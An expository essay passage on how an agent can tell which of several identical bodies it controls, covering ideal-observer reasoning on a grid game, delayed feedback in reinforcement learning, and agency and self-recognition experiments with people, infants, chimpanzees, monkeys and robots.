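Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in networks. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical processors without names cannot always choose a leader by a deterministic procedure. In a ring, for example, all the processors begin in the same state and run the same program, so they all send and receive the same messages and move to the same next state. If one declares itself the leader, they all do. Similarly, the two instances on the grid need to give different answers, "square 1" for one and "square 2" for the other, but they have no way to arrive at them.

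A and B can break the tie by each choosing among the four keys at random. They will press different keys after an average of 1.3 steps, and each will then see which square it controls. With three copies that all press at random, the game is the same as the basic one with three random squares, and the player again needs 1.8 presses on average.

The agent's best strategy against a recording is to do something unusual, because the recording follows its old habits. This doesn't work against a copy, which follows the agent's current policy and is just as likely to choose the unusual actions. Against a copy, the agent should instead be as unpredictable as possible. The sum of squares above is smallest when every action has the same probability, so with four keys the match probability is at least 0.25 under any policy.

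The two instances also need separate sources of randomness. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and two instances with the same seed can draw the same "random" keys. Researchers also often let an agent choose at random during training, then make it take its most probable action during the test. Either setting can make a copy that was easy to distinguish move exactly like the agent. An experimenter who overlooked this might report that an agent had failed to identify its body when the movements gave it no way to do so.

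Private information also breaks the tie. The grid game already provides some, because a player scores only when its own square enters the goal. Suppose the trial continues after a square reaches the goal, and A and B, still pressing the same keys, steer square 1 there. One of them receives a point and the other doesn't, so their histories differ and each can tell which square is its own. With more squares, an instance would have to try them one at a time, and an unlucky one might bring all the others to the goal before its own.

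### Identity labels

Engineers who train teams of agents face the same kind of tie. They often use one neural network for the whole team, because a shared network can learn from every agent's experience and takes less computation to train than several separate ones. But two agents with the same observation then have the same action probabilities, so two robots that meet at a narrow doorway may both step forward or both wait.

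A common remedy is to include each agent's number in its observation as an identity label. The network can then learn to act differently depending on the number, so that robot 1 goes through the door and robot 2 waits.

On the grid, if the experimenter paints a number on each square and tells each instance its own number, the instance already knows which square it controls. If the squares still look identical and the number appears only in the instance's private observation, the instance still has to find its square, but it can now behave differently from its copies. With four instances, number 1 could start with "up", number 2 with "down", number 3 with "left" and number 4 with "right". All four squares then make different moves, and every instance finds its own after one press. Sixteen instances would need two presses, because four keys allow 16 different sequences of two.

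The label works only if the policy uses it. An agent that trained alone, always with the same number in its observation, had no reason to learn to use that number. If experimenters then put it among copies of itself and change the numbers, it may well ignore them.

### What the copy can see

The phrase "a second instance of the agent's policy" doesn't specify what that instance sees and remembers, and these details greatly affect how hard the test is.

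In the simplest design, the copy is another player that sees the grid, remembers its own key presses and has its own square to find. Once the copy and the agent have pressed different keys, their memories differ, and each can start to steer its own square to the goal. They then often need to go in different directions, so the match probability drops, to about 0.02 if the squares are on opposite sides of the goal and the policy makes its preferred move 97 percent of the time.

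An experimenter can instead give the copy everything that the agent sees and remembers, including the agent's own presses. The copy then chooses a move for the agent's situation, and the decoy makes that move wherever it is. If the agent's square has to go right to reach the goal, the decoy usually goes right too, even if this takes it away from the goal. The match probability stays at 0.94 at every such step, because each new choice starts from the agent's memory and isn't affected by earlier divergences. When the keys are reliable, the agent still needs to see only one mismatch. When they sometimes fail, it needs several, and the copy chooses a different key only once every 17 steps on average.

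| Decoy | Match probability under the agent's usual policy | How the agent can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from the same situation | 0.94 | Press an unusual key |
| Copy with the agent's view and memory, separate randomness | 0.94 | Press keys at random |
| Copy with the agent's view and memory, no separate randomness | 1 | Movement cannot expose it; the reward can |
| Copy with its own memory, on the opposite side of the goal, after the first divergence | 0.02 | Play normally |

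Some agents look out from their own bodies, as in the mirrored room of *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. A copy of such an agent elsewhere in the room would normally see a different picture, so even a deterministic copy would soon act differently. But two copies at opposite ends of a perfectly symmetrical room would see the same picture and keep making the same moves relative to their own bodies.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a learning agent must find its body among exact copies of itself, though one may exist under a different name. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes *extended environments*, which can call the agent's own action-function, the rule that determines its actions. In one of them, the agent plays a prediction game against an opponent controlled by the same function. This game has no bodies for the agent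 to tell apart, but the same method could control the decoys on a grid.

In another of these environments, SelfRecognition, the agent reads statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and earns a reward for judging correctly whether they are true. This tests whether the agent knows what it *would* do. Knowing this could help it rule out a decoy that behaves differently, but not an exact copy, which would do the same things. To tell itself from a copy, the agent needs to keep track of what it *is* doing, so it could judge every statement correctly and still fail to find its square.

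### When another person makes the same movements

Experimenters can't copy a person exactly, but they can have someone imitate her. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, Nomura, Ogata and Miyake (2019) did this with one cursor that either of two people might seem to be moving. The participant sat across a desk from the experimenter, with one hand hidden under the desk, and swept a mouse from side to side. The cursor, on a screen between them, followed the mouse after a delay of 94 to 1,216 milliseconds. In one condition, the experimenter swept a second mouse in full view, about 0.4 seconds behind the participant. His mouse never affected the cursor, and the participants knew this.

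After each trial, participants said who they felt had controlled the cursor: themselves, the experimenter, both or nobody. Nomura and colleagues then estimated the delay at which half of the answers were "the experimenter" or "nobody". This delay was shorter when the experimenter moved his hand (621 milliseconds) than when he kept it still (809 milliseconds), mainly because more participants said he was in control.

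The timing makes this answer understandable. With a delay of 468 milliseconds, the cursor was almost half a second behind the participant's hand but only about 50 milliseconds behind the experimenter's. An observer who knew nothing about the equipment would have found the experimenter the more plausible cause. But the participants knew about the equipment. An ideal observer with their knowledge would have given the experimenter a prior probability of zero, which no well-timed movement could have raised. The participants' reported feelings did not follow this calculation. In earlier experiments that Nomura and colleagues discuss, people also credited their own actions to someone else, but they had not known who was responsible, so their answers could have been sensible guesses.

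In another condition, participants held the mouse still while the cursor replayed their own movements from the practice session and the experimenter moved along with it. Many again felt that the experimenter was in control when the cursor followed his hand closely. They felt this less often when the cursor moved before his hand did, as expected if people assume that causes come before effects. At a delay of 675 milliseconds, half of the answers attributed no control to him. This threshold fell to 531 milliseconds when the participant was also moving and actually controlled the cursor. When both people moved, each seemed to lose control of the cursor at a shorter delay than when moving alone.

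Some participants chose "both of us". In the grid game, the probabilities for the squares must add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers the rest. The feeling of control doesn't seem to work this way, since people can feel they share control with someone who has none. Nomura and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when people dance together or play in an orchestra.

The sample was small, with 24 participants, 20 of whom were included in the analysis. The results also rely on self-reports, and listing "Experimenter" among the answers may encourage some people to choose it. Nomura and colleagues defend the use of self-reports by citing earlier work in which they largely agreed with an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive one's own action and its effect as closer together in time. That work concerned people's sense of their own agency, so it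 offers less support for their reports about someone else's. One of the four people excluded from the analysis had answered "Myself" in every trial where the mouse worked, regardless of the delay or what the experimenter did, apparently relying only on knowing who controlled the cursor.

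## Delayed feedback

In Nomura and colleagues' experiment, people began to doubt that they controlled a cursor when it responded late. A player of the grid game can make the same mistake about her own square. Suppose the square obeys every key three steps late. She presses "up" and it goes left, because she pressed "left" three steps ago. If she presses keys at random and compares each move with the key she has just pressed, her own square matches a quarter of the time, as often as a random decoy.

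When feedback is delayed, an ideal observer that assumes reliable keys and no delay rules out all four squares after two presses on average, which shows that one of its assumptions is false. An observer that allows for unreliable keys doesn't reach this contradiction. It keeps favouring whichever square has the most matches by luck, often with high confidence.

### Testing squares and delays together

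The player can avoid this mistake by testing pairs of a square and a delay. If the delay is between zero and five steps, four squares and six delays give 24 pairs, each with a prior of 1/24. To test the pair "square 2, delay 3", she compares each move of square 2 with the key she pressed three steps earlier. We assume again that the keys have labels and always work, and that the decoys move at random. Her own square also moves at random until her first press reaches it, because otherwise she could identify it as the only square standing still.

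With a delay of five, her first press takes effect only at the sixth step, so the first five moves are no evidence for or against that delay. From then on, every step tests all 24 pairs. A wrong pair passes each step with probability 1/4. This is true even of the right square with the wrong delay, because the keys she presses at different steps are unrelated. Once a pair has passed *n* of these steps in a row, its probability is

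1 / (1 + 23(1/4)ⁿ)

or about 74 percent after three steps, 92 after four and 98 after five. If she keeps track of all 24 pairs, the true one reaches an average of about 84, 96 and 99 percent, because she also benefits from seeing the other pairs fail.

The player therefore needs only one or two extra matches when she doesn't know the delay, even though there are six times as many possibilities as before. Waiting for the feedback can slow her down more. If the delay could be anything up to 100 steps, she would need only about two more matches than with a maximum of five, but she couldn't begin to test the longest delay until step 101.

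A square with a long delay looks much like a replay decoy because both repeat the player's earlier moves, but only the delayed square will eventually move in response to the key the player presses now.

### Why repeating a key hides the delay

Suppose the player has pressed "up" for longer than the longest possible delay. Her square now moves up at every step, whether it responds to the latest press or the one from five steps ago. Pressing "up" again can help her find the square, but she can't learn the delay from it. If all six delays were equally likely initially, no pair of square and delay can reach a probability above 1/6, however long she continues.

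She can find the delay by changing keys once. If she presses "right" once and her square goes right four steps later, the delay is four. Regular patterns are less useful. If she alternates between "left" and "right", delays of zero, two and four all produce the same moves. If she cycles through all four keys in a fixed order, she can't tell a delay of zero from a delay of four.

A player who already knows which square is hers may still overshoot the column of a distant goal. She holds "right" until the square reaches that column, then presses "up". With a delay of five steps, five presses of "right" have not yet taken effect, so the square moves five cells too far before it turns.

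### When the delay keeps changing

A random delay makes the evidence much weaker. Suppose one of the player's last six key presses, picked at random, determines each move. If she also presses keys at random, each step gives her an average of only 0.44 bits of evidence about whether a given square is hers, compared with 2 bits under a fixed delay that she knows.

She can do better by holding one key. After six presses of "up", every press that could determine her square's next move is an "up", so the square has to go up. She again gets 2 bits per step, as long as the decoys still move at random. Holding a key helps her find the square because the timing no longer matters, though it is a poor way to learn a fixed delay.

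### How a reinforcement learner copes

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the *Markov property*, that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Delay breaks this assumption. With a five-step delay, the same picture of the grid and the same key can lead to different next pictures, because the next move depends on the key the agent pressed five steps earlier.

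The usual remedy is to add the missing actions to the state. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, write this *augmented state* as

*x*(*t*) = (*s*(*t* − *d*), *a*(*t* − *d*), …, *a*(*t* − 1))

where *s*(*t* − *d*) is the latest state the agent has seen and the rest are the *d* actions it has chosen since. In their setting the observations arrive late. If the keys are slow instead, the agent sees the present state but needs the same *d* actions to predict what comes next.

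Adding the actions taken during the delay to the state restores the Markov property, but the number of states grows quickly. With four actions, a delay of five steps multiplies it by 4⁵, or 1,024, and a delay of ten steps multiplies it by more than a million. An agent that has to learn about each of these states separately needs far more experience.

However, many of the new states are redundant. Away from the edges of the grid, "up, right" and "right, up" bring a square to the same cell. Lee and colleagues merge augmented states that imply the same beliefs about the present. They prove that this leaves no more states than there were without the delay if actions have fully predictable results. Their simpler practical method, D²HPG, matches late observations with the corresponding actions, learns from these pairs what to do without a delay, and uses the result to guide the policy that acts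 under delay.

They tested it on simulated bodies with fixed delays. The table gives average scores over a million steps of training for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Without a delay, a standard learner scored 8,608.

| Delay | Learner that ignores the delay | Learner with the augmented state | D²HPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −276 | 2,131 | 5,226 |
| 10 steps | −281 | 946 | 4,551 |
| 20 steps | −262 | 111 | 4,089 |

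The learner that ignores the delay does about as badly as a random policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, an earlier paper from the same group (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives the random policy's score as −285. The augmented state helps at short delays but loses nearly all its benefit at longer ones. Delay does less harm in simpler tasks. When the learner only had to balance a pole, the augmented state still gave 932 points at a delay of ten, compared with 964 without a delay, but fell to 341 at a delay of 20.

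The 2025 paper handles observations that arrive after a random delay by making the agent wait. If no observation takes longer than ten steps, the agent uses each one exactly ten steps after the event, even if it arrived sooner. This turns a random delay into a fixed one, so existing methods for fixed delays apply. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a standard learner without a delay, this approach averaged 0.91, 0.81 and 0.48 across six tasks with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The best competing methods averaged 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37. The approach scored almost as it did under a fixed delay of the same maximum length, so the randomness itself had little effect on performance. The drawback is that the agent always acts on information as old as the maximum delay.

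Waiting works because a late picture still shows what happened at a particular step. It wouldn't help the player whose keys take effect after a random time, because even with every picture, the player couldn't tell which press caused which move. Zhao, Shi and colleagues study random action delays in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026). Their agent learns a model of how the parts of a scene affect each other and uses it to predict the results of its actions. On simulated control tasks, random delays hurt its performance much less than that of the standard learners they compared it with.

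In all these tasks the agent has only one body, so it never has to find out which one it controls. Late pictures are more valuable to an agent that must find its body among several. If the agent knows its square and the picture from step 8 arrives before the one from step 7, it can ignore the older picture, because the newer one shows where everything is. An agent still looking for its square needs both, since each missing picture hides a move it could have compared with a key press. The last *d* actions are not enough for this comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes a version of the augmented state that also includes past states, which would give the agent the moves it needs.

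*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this more general situation, in which a single observation doesn't reveal the whole state and observations can arrive out of order. The paper shows that stacking past observations is not enough for reliable performance. Its agent keeps a belief about the present state. When a late observation arrives, the agent goes back to the step it belongs to and recalculates its belief from there. For steps whose observations are still missing, it relies on its learned model of what usually happens next. An agent trained with a wide range of delays did much better when the test delays were shorter, and only slightly worse when they were longer. The method assumes that every observation has a time stamp.

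### How people experience a lag

Healthy adults can notice a delay between a movement and its visible effect once it exceeds about 100 to 150 milliseconds, according to earlier work cited in *Explicit Agency in Patients with Cervical Dystonia* (Delorme, Roze and colleagues, 2016). Noticing a delay doesn't necessarily mean losing the feeling of control, which Nomura and colleagues' participants often kept at much longer delays.

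Delorme and colleagues asked 20 healthy adults to catch falling Xs and avoid falling Os by moving a cursor with a mouse. After each 15-second game, participants rated their control over the cursor from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Average control rating | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cursor | 73 | 74% |
| Random noise in the cursor's position and timing | 31 | 40% |
| Fixed lag of 500 milliseconds | 20 | 24% |
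| Normal cursor, near misses count as hits | 83 | 94% |

The ratings closely follow the number of hits. In the last condition the mouse worked exactly as usual, yet participants reported more control than with the normal cursor, so the ratings partly measured how well the game was going. An experimenter who uses such ratings to measure the effect of a delay will also measure the frustration of missing targets.

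Tarrano, Galléa and colleagues (2024), in *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia*, used a similar task and described the noisy condition as a random time interval between the mouse and the cursor. They expected a fixed lag to reduce the feeling of control less than a random one, since people can learn to adjust to a constant delay. Delorme's healthy participants, however, rated their control lower with the fixed lag. These participants had only six short games with it, mixed in with the other conditions, so they may not have had time to adjust. The noise may also have been a milder disturbance than half a second of lag, judging by the hit rates.

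Delorme and colleagues were mainly interested in patients with cervical dystonia, which causes involuntary contractions of the neck muscles. Under the lag, 19 patients hit about as many targets as the healthy adults (22 percent). But the healthy adults rated their control lower than their performance, as though they realised that the cursor was partly causing their misses, while the patients rated the two almost the same. This difference was statistically significant but small. It suggests that people can steer about equally well with a lag but differ in how much they recognise it as a loss of control.

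### Infants watching their own legs

Experimenters can test infants, who can't rate their control or steer a cursor to a goal, by measuring where they look. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) seated five-month-olds in front of two screens. One showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. All the infants wore yellow booties, and each infant's live video became the recording for the next, so both screens showed legs filmed under the same conditions.

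The five-month-olds spent 65 percent of their looking time on the other infant's legs. They might have compared the screen with the sight of their own legs, so Bahrick and Watson hid these under a large bib in a second experiment, where infants spent 66 percent of their looking time on the other infant's legs. In a third experiment, the second screen showed a replay decoy, an earlier recording of the same infant in the same clothes. Infants looked at the recording 69 percent of the time, and 18 of the 20 preferred it. They must have compared the video with *proprioception*, the sense of how one's own limbs are moving.

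Bahrick and Watson suggest that the older infants looked longer at the recording because the live view was boring, since it added nothing to what they could already feel. Three-month-olds had no overall preference, but most of them looked much longer at one screen than the other. Some may still have found the live view more interesting, although a habit of looking to one side would produce the same pattern. Bahrick and Watson acknowledge that even an older infant could detect that the live view matched its movements without perceiving that the legs on the screen were its own.

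Unlike a recording, delayed feedback is still contingent on the viewer's movements, but it arrives later. In *Discrimination between real-time and delayed visual feedback of self-performed leg movements*, Zmyj, Hauf and Striano showed infants two live views of their own legs and, after a minute, delayed one by three seconds. Three-month-olds looked equally at both. Six-month-olds tended to look longer at the delayed view, but the preference was statistically significant only in nine-month-olds.

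The result at six months is unreliable. Zmyj's *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, which later appeared as *Infants' sense of self revisited* (2025), describes two further studies. In the first, six-month-olds had no preference for the delayed video. Those who moved their legs more looked at it longer during the first minute, but not over the full four minutes. In the second, a new group was tested twice and preferred the delayed video both times, but an infant's preference in the first test didn't predict its preference in the second. An individual infant's looking time is therefore a poor measure of its sense of agency.

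Based on the ideal observer, the results might vary partly because infants move differently. An infant that barely moves produces little evidence, and kicking in a steady rhythm may make the delayed view look much like the live one, as alternating between two keys does on the grid. Recording the timing of the kicks as well as their number might help.

Another disadvantage of using legs is that infants know what legs look like. *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment* describes a design closer to the cursor tests. Forty infants between 5 and 12 months old watched three coloured shapes on a screen. One followed the infant's own head movements, and the other two followed head movements recorded from earlier infants.

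Detecting a delay between two events doesn't always require control over either one. *Body Perception in Newborns* reports that newborns can distinguish a touch that coincides with what they see on a face from one that is five seconds out of sync. The newborns made no movement that could have caused either event. A looking preference can therefore show that an infant is sensitive to timing without showing that it knows what it controls.

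### Recognising an image from the past

Researchers also use delayed video to test whether a child or an animal understands that it persists over time. Unlike a mirror, a recording from a few minutes ago shows a child how she looked then, so she has to work out what this implies about how she looks now.

For *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996) filmed 42 children aged two to four playing an unusual game, and used the recordings for a delayed version of the mirror test. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* describes a later version. The child searches for a cracker under three containers, and the experimenter touches the child's forehead while praising her. After two rounds, when the child is used to this, the experimenter secretly leaves a sticker on her forehead. The child then watches the video. If she reaches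 for her own head, she has connected the child on the screen with herself.

Children usually pass the ordinary mirror test at 18 to 24 months, but they typically pass the delayed version only at about four years. *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions* explains the gap with Povinelli's distinction between a "present self", which is all the ordinary test requires, and a self that connects past actions with current ones.

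But even a short delay can make children fail. *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* (Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa, 2017) describes a study in which three-year-olds removed a sticker from their heads while watching themselves live or with a one-second delay, but not with a two-second delay. A child probably doesn't need to understand her personal past to deal with an image that is two seconds old. She may just not notice that the image is following her movements, which is the problem of finding a body with an unknown delay.

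Recognising oneself in a delayed live image and recognising oneself in an old recording are different abilities. With a two-second delay, the child still controls the image, so she can identify it by moving and watching it move two seconds later. Nothing she does now affects a recording from several minutes ago, so she has to recognise the child in it by appearance, or remember the game, and then realise that the sticker is probably still there. An agent on the grid could identify its square perfectly with a lag of five steps but have no way to recognise it in a picture from an earlier game, because all the squares look the same.

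A child who recognises herself in an old recording may still have good reason not to reach for the sticker it shows on her head. Scientific American's *Are Very Young Children Stuck in the Perpetual Present?* describes a follow-up study by Povinelli that compared a brief delay with an extreme one. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds reached up after the brief delay, but children of the same age did not after the extreme delay, apparently because they understood that the sticker might no longer be there. Fewer than half of the three-year-olds reached up in either case.

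Hirata and colleagues tested five chimpanzees with live and delayed video. They openly placed ten small stickers on a chimpanzee's face and head, waited two minutes, and then played a two-minute video. The video showed the chimpanzee live or with a delay of one, two or four seconds. In four control conditions, it showed either the same chimpanzee filmed more than a week earlier or a familiar human, each with or without stickers. Every chimpanzee saw each type of video five times over more than two years.

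Three of the five consistently removed stickers while watching the live and delayed videos. These were also the three that had removed stickers in front of a mirror. They spent about as much time touching their faces during the delayed videos as during the live one, and much less during the control videos. Each removed at least one sticker the first time it saw a delayed video, so they didn't need practice.

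The chimpanzees knew about the stickers and sometimes found them by touch, so the total number removed is a weak measure. Across the group, this total didn't differ significantly between the eight conditions, but the number removed while watching the screen did. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* also points out that the control videos included humans but no other chimpanzees. The old videos of the same animal partly make up for this, but Hirata and colleagues had cut every scene in which it touched its own face or head, to prevent accidental matches with its current movements. The chimpanzees therefore saw a chimpanzee touching its face only in the live and delayed videos, and this sight alone might have encouraged them to touch their own faces.

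Hirata and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees, like children of four and older, can cope with a separation in time in their concept of self. The results would fit equally well if the chimpanzee identified itself by movement, with a lag of up to four seconds, because it still controlled the image in all three delay conditions. The week-old videos don't distinguish between these explanations, because a chimpanzee that recognised itself in one would still have had no reason to look for that day's stickers. A better test would follow the procedure for children, with a secretly placed sticker and a recording from a few minutes earlier that doesn't respond to the animal.

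## Changed controls and changed bodies

Delaying the feedback doesn't change which square the player controls or what her keys do. Experimenters can also change either one, by switching her control to another square or remapping her keys.

### The first surprising step

Suppose the player has been steering square 1 without trouble, but then she presses "up" and it goes left. If someone has remapped the keys, "up" may now mean left. If there has been a body switch, square 1 has become a decoy and went left by chance.

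Square 1 looks the same either way, so she has to check the other squares. After a body switch, one of them must have gone up, provided the keys are reliable. After a remapping, the other three are still decoys, and the chance that none of them went up is (3/4)³, or 42 percent. If none did, she can rule out a body switch at once. If exactly one did, that result is only 4/3 times as likely after a body switch as after a remapping, because a decoy often goes up by chance.

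She can learn more by pressing "up" again. If the keys have changed, square 1 will go left again, but if it has become a decoy, there is only a one in four chance that it will.

A remapping can also go unnoticed for a long time. If someone has swapped "left" and "right", the player won't find out while she presses only "up" and "down". But after a body switch, her old square's movement fails to match three presses in four, whichever keys she uses. An experimenter who measures adaptation time after a remapping should therefore start counting when the agent first presses a changed key. Otherwise, an agent that avoids the changed keys will seem to have adapted instantly.

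### Learning the new keys

If both the square and the keys may have changed, the player must again consider all 96 combinations of four squares and 24 key assignments. Call the keys A, B, C and D. She presses A, and the squares go up, left, left and down. Any square could still be hers, but each now has only six possible assignments, so 24 combinations remain. She presses A again, and only squares 1 and 3 repeat their moves, which leaves 12. On the third press, only square 1 repeats its move, so it is hers, with six possible assignments. Pressing B cuts these to two, and pressing C leaves one, because D must produce the remaining direction.

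The player could instead press A, B and C once each and then continue with any key. Her own square must make a different move for each of the three keys, and a decoy has a 3/8 chance of making three different moves by luck. The table compares the two plans when the decoys move at random.

| Plan | Average presses to find the square | Average presses to find the square and all the keys |
|---|---|---|
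| Repeat one key until one square is left, then try two others | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Try three different keys, then continue with any key | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The second plan works only because no two keys do the same thing. If two keys could do the same thing, there would be 256 possible assignments, and pressing a new key would not help her tell which square is hers. She would have to repeat keys to see which square responds the same way each time.

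If the player is sure that only the keys have changed, she needs just three presses, one for each of three keys. She doesn't have to relearn how to reach the goal, since "go up, then right" is still a good plan. An artificial agent can benefit in the same way if its designers separate the plan from the keys. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025), the policy chooses among abstract actions, and a decoder translates each choice into one of the agent's current actions. When the set of actions changes, the agent needs an updated decoder but can keep its policy.

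Learned systems usually need far more than three presses to learn new controls. *AdaWorld* (2025) describes a *world model*, a network that predicts the next image from the current one and the chosen action. The paper adapts this model to the controls of an unfamiliar game or simulator using 100 samples of each action and 800 steps of further training. On Minecraft, the adapted model's predictions scored 21.6 on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 19.4 for a model first trained without information about actions. The comparison with the grid is a little unfair, because the world model also had to learn what an unfamiliar game looks like.

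### A cursor that does the opposite

Some decoys respond to the player's keys as reliably as her own square does. Suppose one cursor on a screen follows the joystick and another always moves the opposite way. If the player pushes left, the first goes left and the second goes right, and if she stops, both stop.

The opposing cursor depends on her actions as much as the normal one does. On a grid with four equally likely actions, each cursor's movement has 2 bits of mutual information with her actions. She can't tell the cursors apart by acting randomly or by choosing clever tests, because every action moves both. If she doesn't know how the joystick works, two explanations fit everything she sees: the first cursor is hers and the joystick is normal, or the second is hers and the joystick is inverted. An ideal observer that starts by giving each explanation a 50 percent probability will stay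 at 50 percent.

Only an expectation about the control mapping can exclude the opposing cursor. If the observer initially considers a normal joystick 19 times as likely as an inverted one, it will give the normal cursor a probability of 95 percent, however long the game lasts. A reward would settle the matter if only one of the cursors could score. Without a reward, there is hardly a fact to discover, since the joystick controls both cursors.

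Couchman's *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys* (2012) reported the experiment with four monkeys discussed earlier, in which the distractor only partly matched the subject's movements. In a later study, which Couchman describes in Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up*, six monkeys and 40 undergraduates moved a cursor for a few seconds and then picked it from a list that included the distractor. The distractor either partly matched the joystick, moved exactly opposite to it, or moved at random. Both species again succeeded, and both found the opposing cursor easier to tell from their own.

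A grid version of the three distractors helps explain this result. In the table, the subject chooses among four moves at random, and the partly matching distractor copies 60% of the subject's moves and otherwise moves at random.

| Cursor | Goes the expected way | Dependence on the subject's actions |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's own | 100% | 2 bits |
| Opposing | 0% | 2 bits |
| Partly matching | 70% | 0.64 bits |
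| Random | 25% | 0 bits |

The opposing cursor moves the wrong way every time, so a subject that judges by direction should find it the easiest to reject. If a subject judges only by how strongly each cursor depends on its actions, it should find the random cursor the easiest to reject and have to guess when the distractor is the opposing cursor. The monkeys and students therefore seem to have judged by direction, using a mapping they already expected.

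Couchman draws a stronger conclusion, that the subjects used awareness of their intentions as well as what they saw. The opposing cursor moves at the same time and over the same distance as the real one, so it is visually equivalent but, on his account, differs in self-agency. He is convincing that the subjects needed more than the timing and distance of the movements to tell the cursors apart. His case that they used awareness of their intentions is weaker because, as in the earlier study, the monkeys may simply have learned a rule for matching movements.

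Smith, Church and colleagues point out in *Launch! Self-Agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys* that nobody can give an animal instructions about agency, and an animal can't declare what it controls. The experimenter therefore has to teach the task through rewards, and the animal may learn only a fixed rule. Khvatov recommends new configurations that such a rule can't handle. For instance, a monkey could spend a session with a single, inverted cursor and then face the inverted and normal cursors together. It would pick the normal cursor if it had only learned to choose whatever follows its hand, but the inverted one if it had updated its expectation about the joystick.

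Some departures from the expected mapping weaken people's feeling of control more than others. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, participants moved a cursor that followed their hand to varying degrees and at varying speeds. Their feeling of control fell sharply as the cursor followed the hand less. Speed had no significant effect overall, but when the cursor followed the hand fully, it felt less controllable at a quarter of its normal speed than at half or full speed. A slowed cursor still moves in the expected direction, so people may tolerate changes of scale better than unexplained movement.

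How closely people check the mapping may also depend on whether they already believe they are in control. *Control over self and others' face* describes participants who used their own head and facial movements to control an image of either their own face or someone else's. They felt less control over their own face than over the other face, and they made a wider range of movements when controlling the other face. The proposed explanation is that people who recognise themselves assume they are in control and watch for errors, while people without this assumption explore and look for any regular link between their actions and what they see. The player of the grid game needs both approaches, watching for errors while the keys behave as expected and searching for whatever regularity is left after a remapping.

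### Noticing a body switch

If the keys never fail, a single mismatch proves that something has changed. If they sometimes fail, the player has to decide whether she has lost her square or the keys have just failed. Statisticians call this problem *change detection*.

Suppose that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that control passes to another square. One key press in ten fails, and the square then moves in a random direction. While the player has control, her square's movement doesn't match the key press 7.5 percent of the time, since a quarter of the failed presses still produce the right move. After a switch, the square is an ordinary decoy, and its movement doesn't match 75 percent of the time. Each mismatch therefore multiplies the odds that a switch has happened by 10.

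We assume that until now she was certain of her square. If it disobeys once, the probability that control has passed to another square is

0.01 × 0.75 / (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.075)

or about 9 percent. Before the next step, she adds the 1 percent chance that a switch happens then. A second mismatch in a row raises the probability to 53 percent and a third to 92 percent. If the second press works instead, the probability falls from 9 percent to about 3.

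These figures use only the old square's moves. The player can do better by watching the other squares too. If one of them matches all three presses and the remaining two match none, the probability of a switch rises to 12, 83 and 99 percent after the first, second and third press, and she also knows which square she now controls. If her old square fails to match a press once and no other square matches it either, the probability stays at 1 percent, because a key must have failed whether or not there was a switch.

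The table shows the consequences of three simple rules for how many mismatches she accepts before giving up her square. It again uses only the old square.

| Mismatches in a row before she gives up | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to notice a real switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 191 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2,561 | 5.5 |

With the first rule, she would abandon the right square about seven times for every real switch. With the third, she would almost never do so, but after each real switch she would spend more than five steps pressing keys for a square she no longer controls. If a false alarm makes her search for more than about five steps, she should wait for three mismatches before giving up. If it makes her search for only one or two steps, she should give up after two mismatches. An agent that recovers very quickly from a body switch may therefore just be quick to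 abandon its square, so experimenters should also count how often it abandons its square when nothing has changed.

The player also needs to know that switches can happen. An observer that assumes the player's square is fixed for the whole game adds up all the evidence since the start, so it takes longer to recover from a later switch. If the switch comes after 100 steps, those steps still count in favour of the old square, and the new one needs about another 100 to catch up.

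### Relearning and revising a model of the body

Most research on changed bodies concerns robots with a broken leg or a jammed joint. These robots never have to identify which body is theirs, so their problem is closer to a remapping of controls than to a body switch. For example, a command that used to produce a step forward now makes the robot stumble.

One option is to learn to walk again by trial and error. This is slow because a learner has to try many movements before it can tell which adjustments help. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists typical learning times for physical legged robots. One four-legged robot with eight joints needed 80 minutes, and another with 12 joints needed three hours, even though it could already walk at the start.

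According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson gave a four-legged, starfish-like robot a self-model in 2006. The model predicted how the robot's body would respond to its motors. When the predictions disagreed with what the robot measured, the program looked for the damage by alternating between two steps. It chose a motor action and recorded the result, then searched for the models that best predicted all the results so far. After losing a leg, the robot used the updated model to find a new way of walking. The search resembles that of a player who chooses her key presses to find her square, except that each of the robot's hypotheses is a possible body shape.

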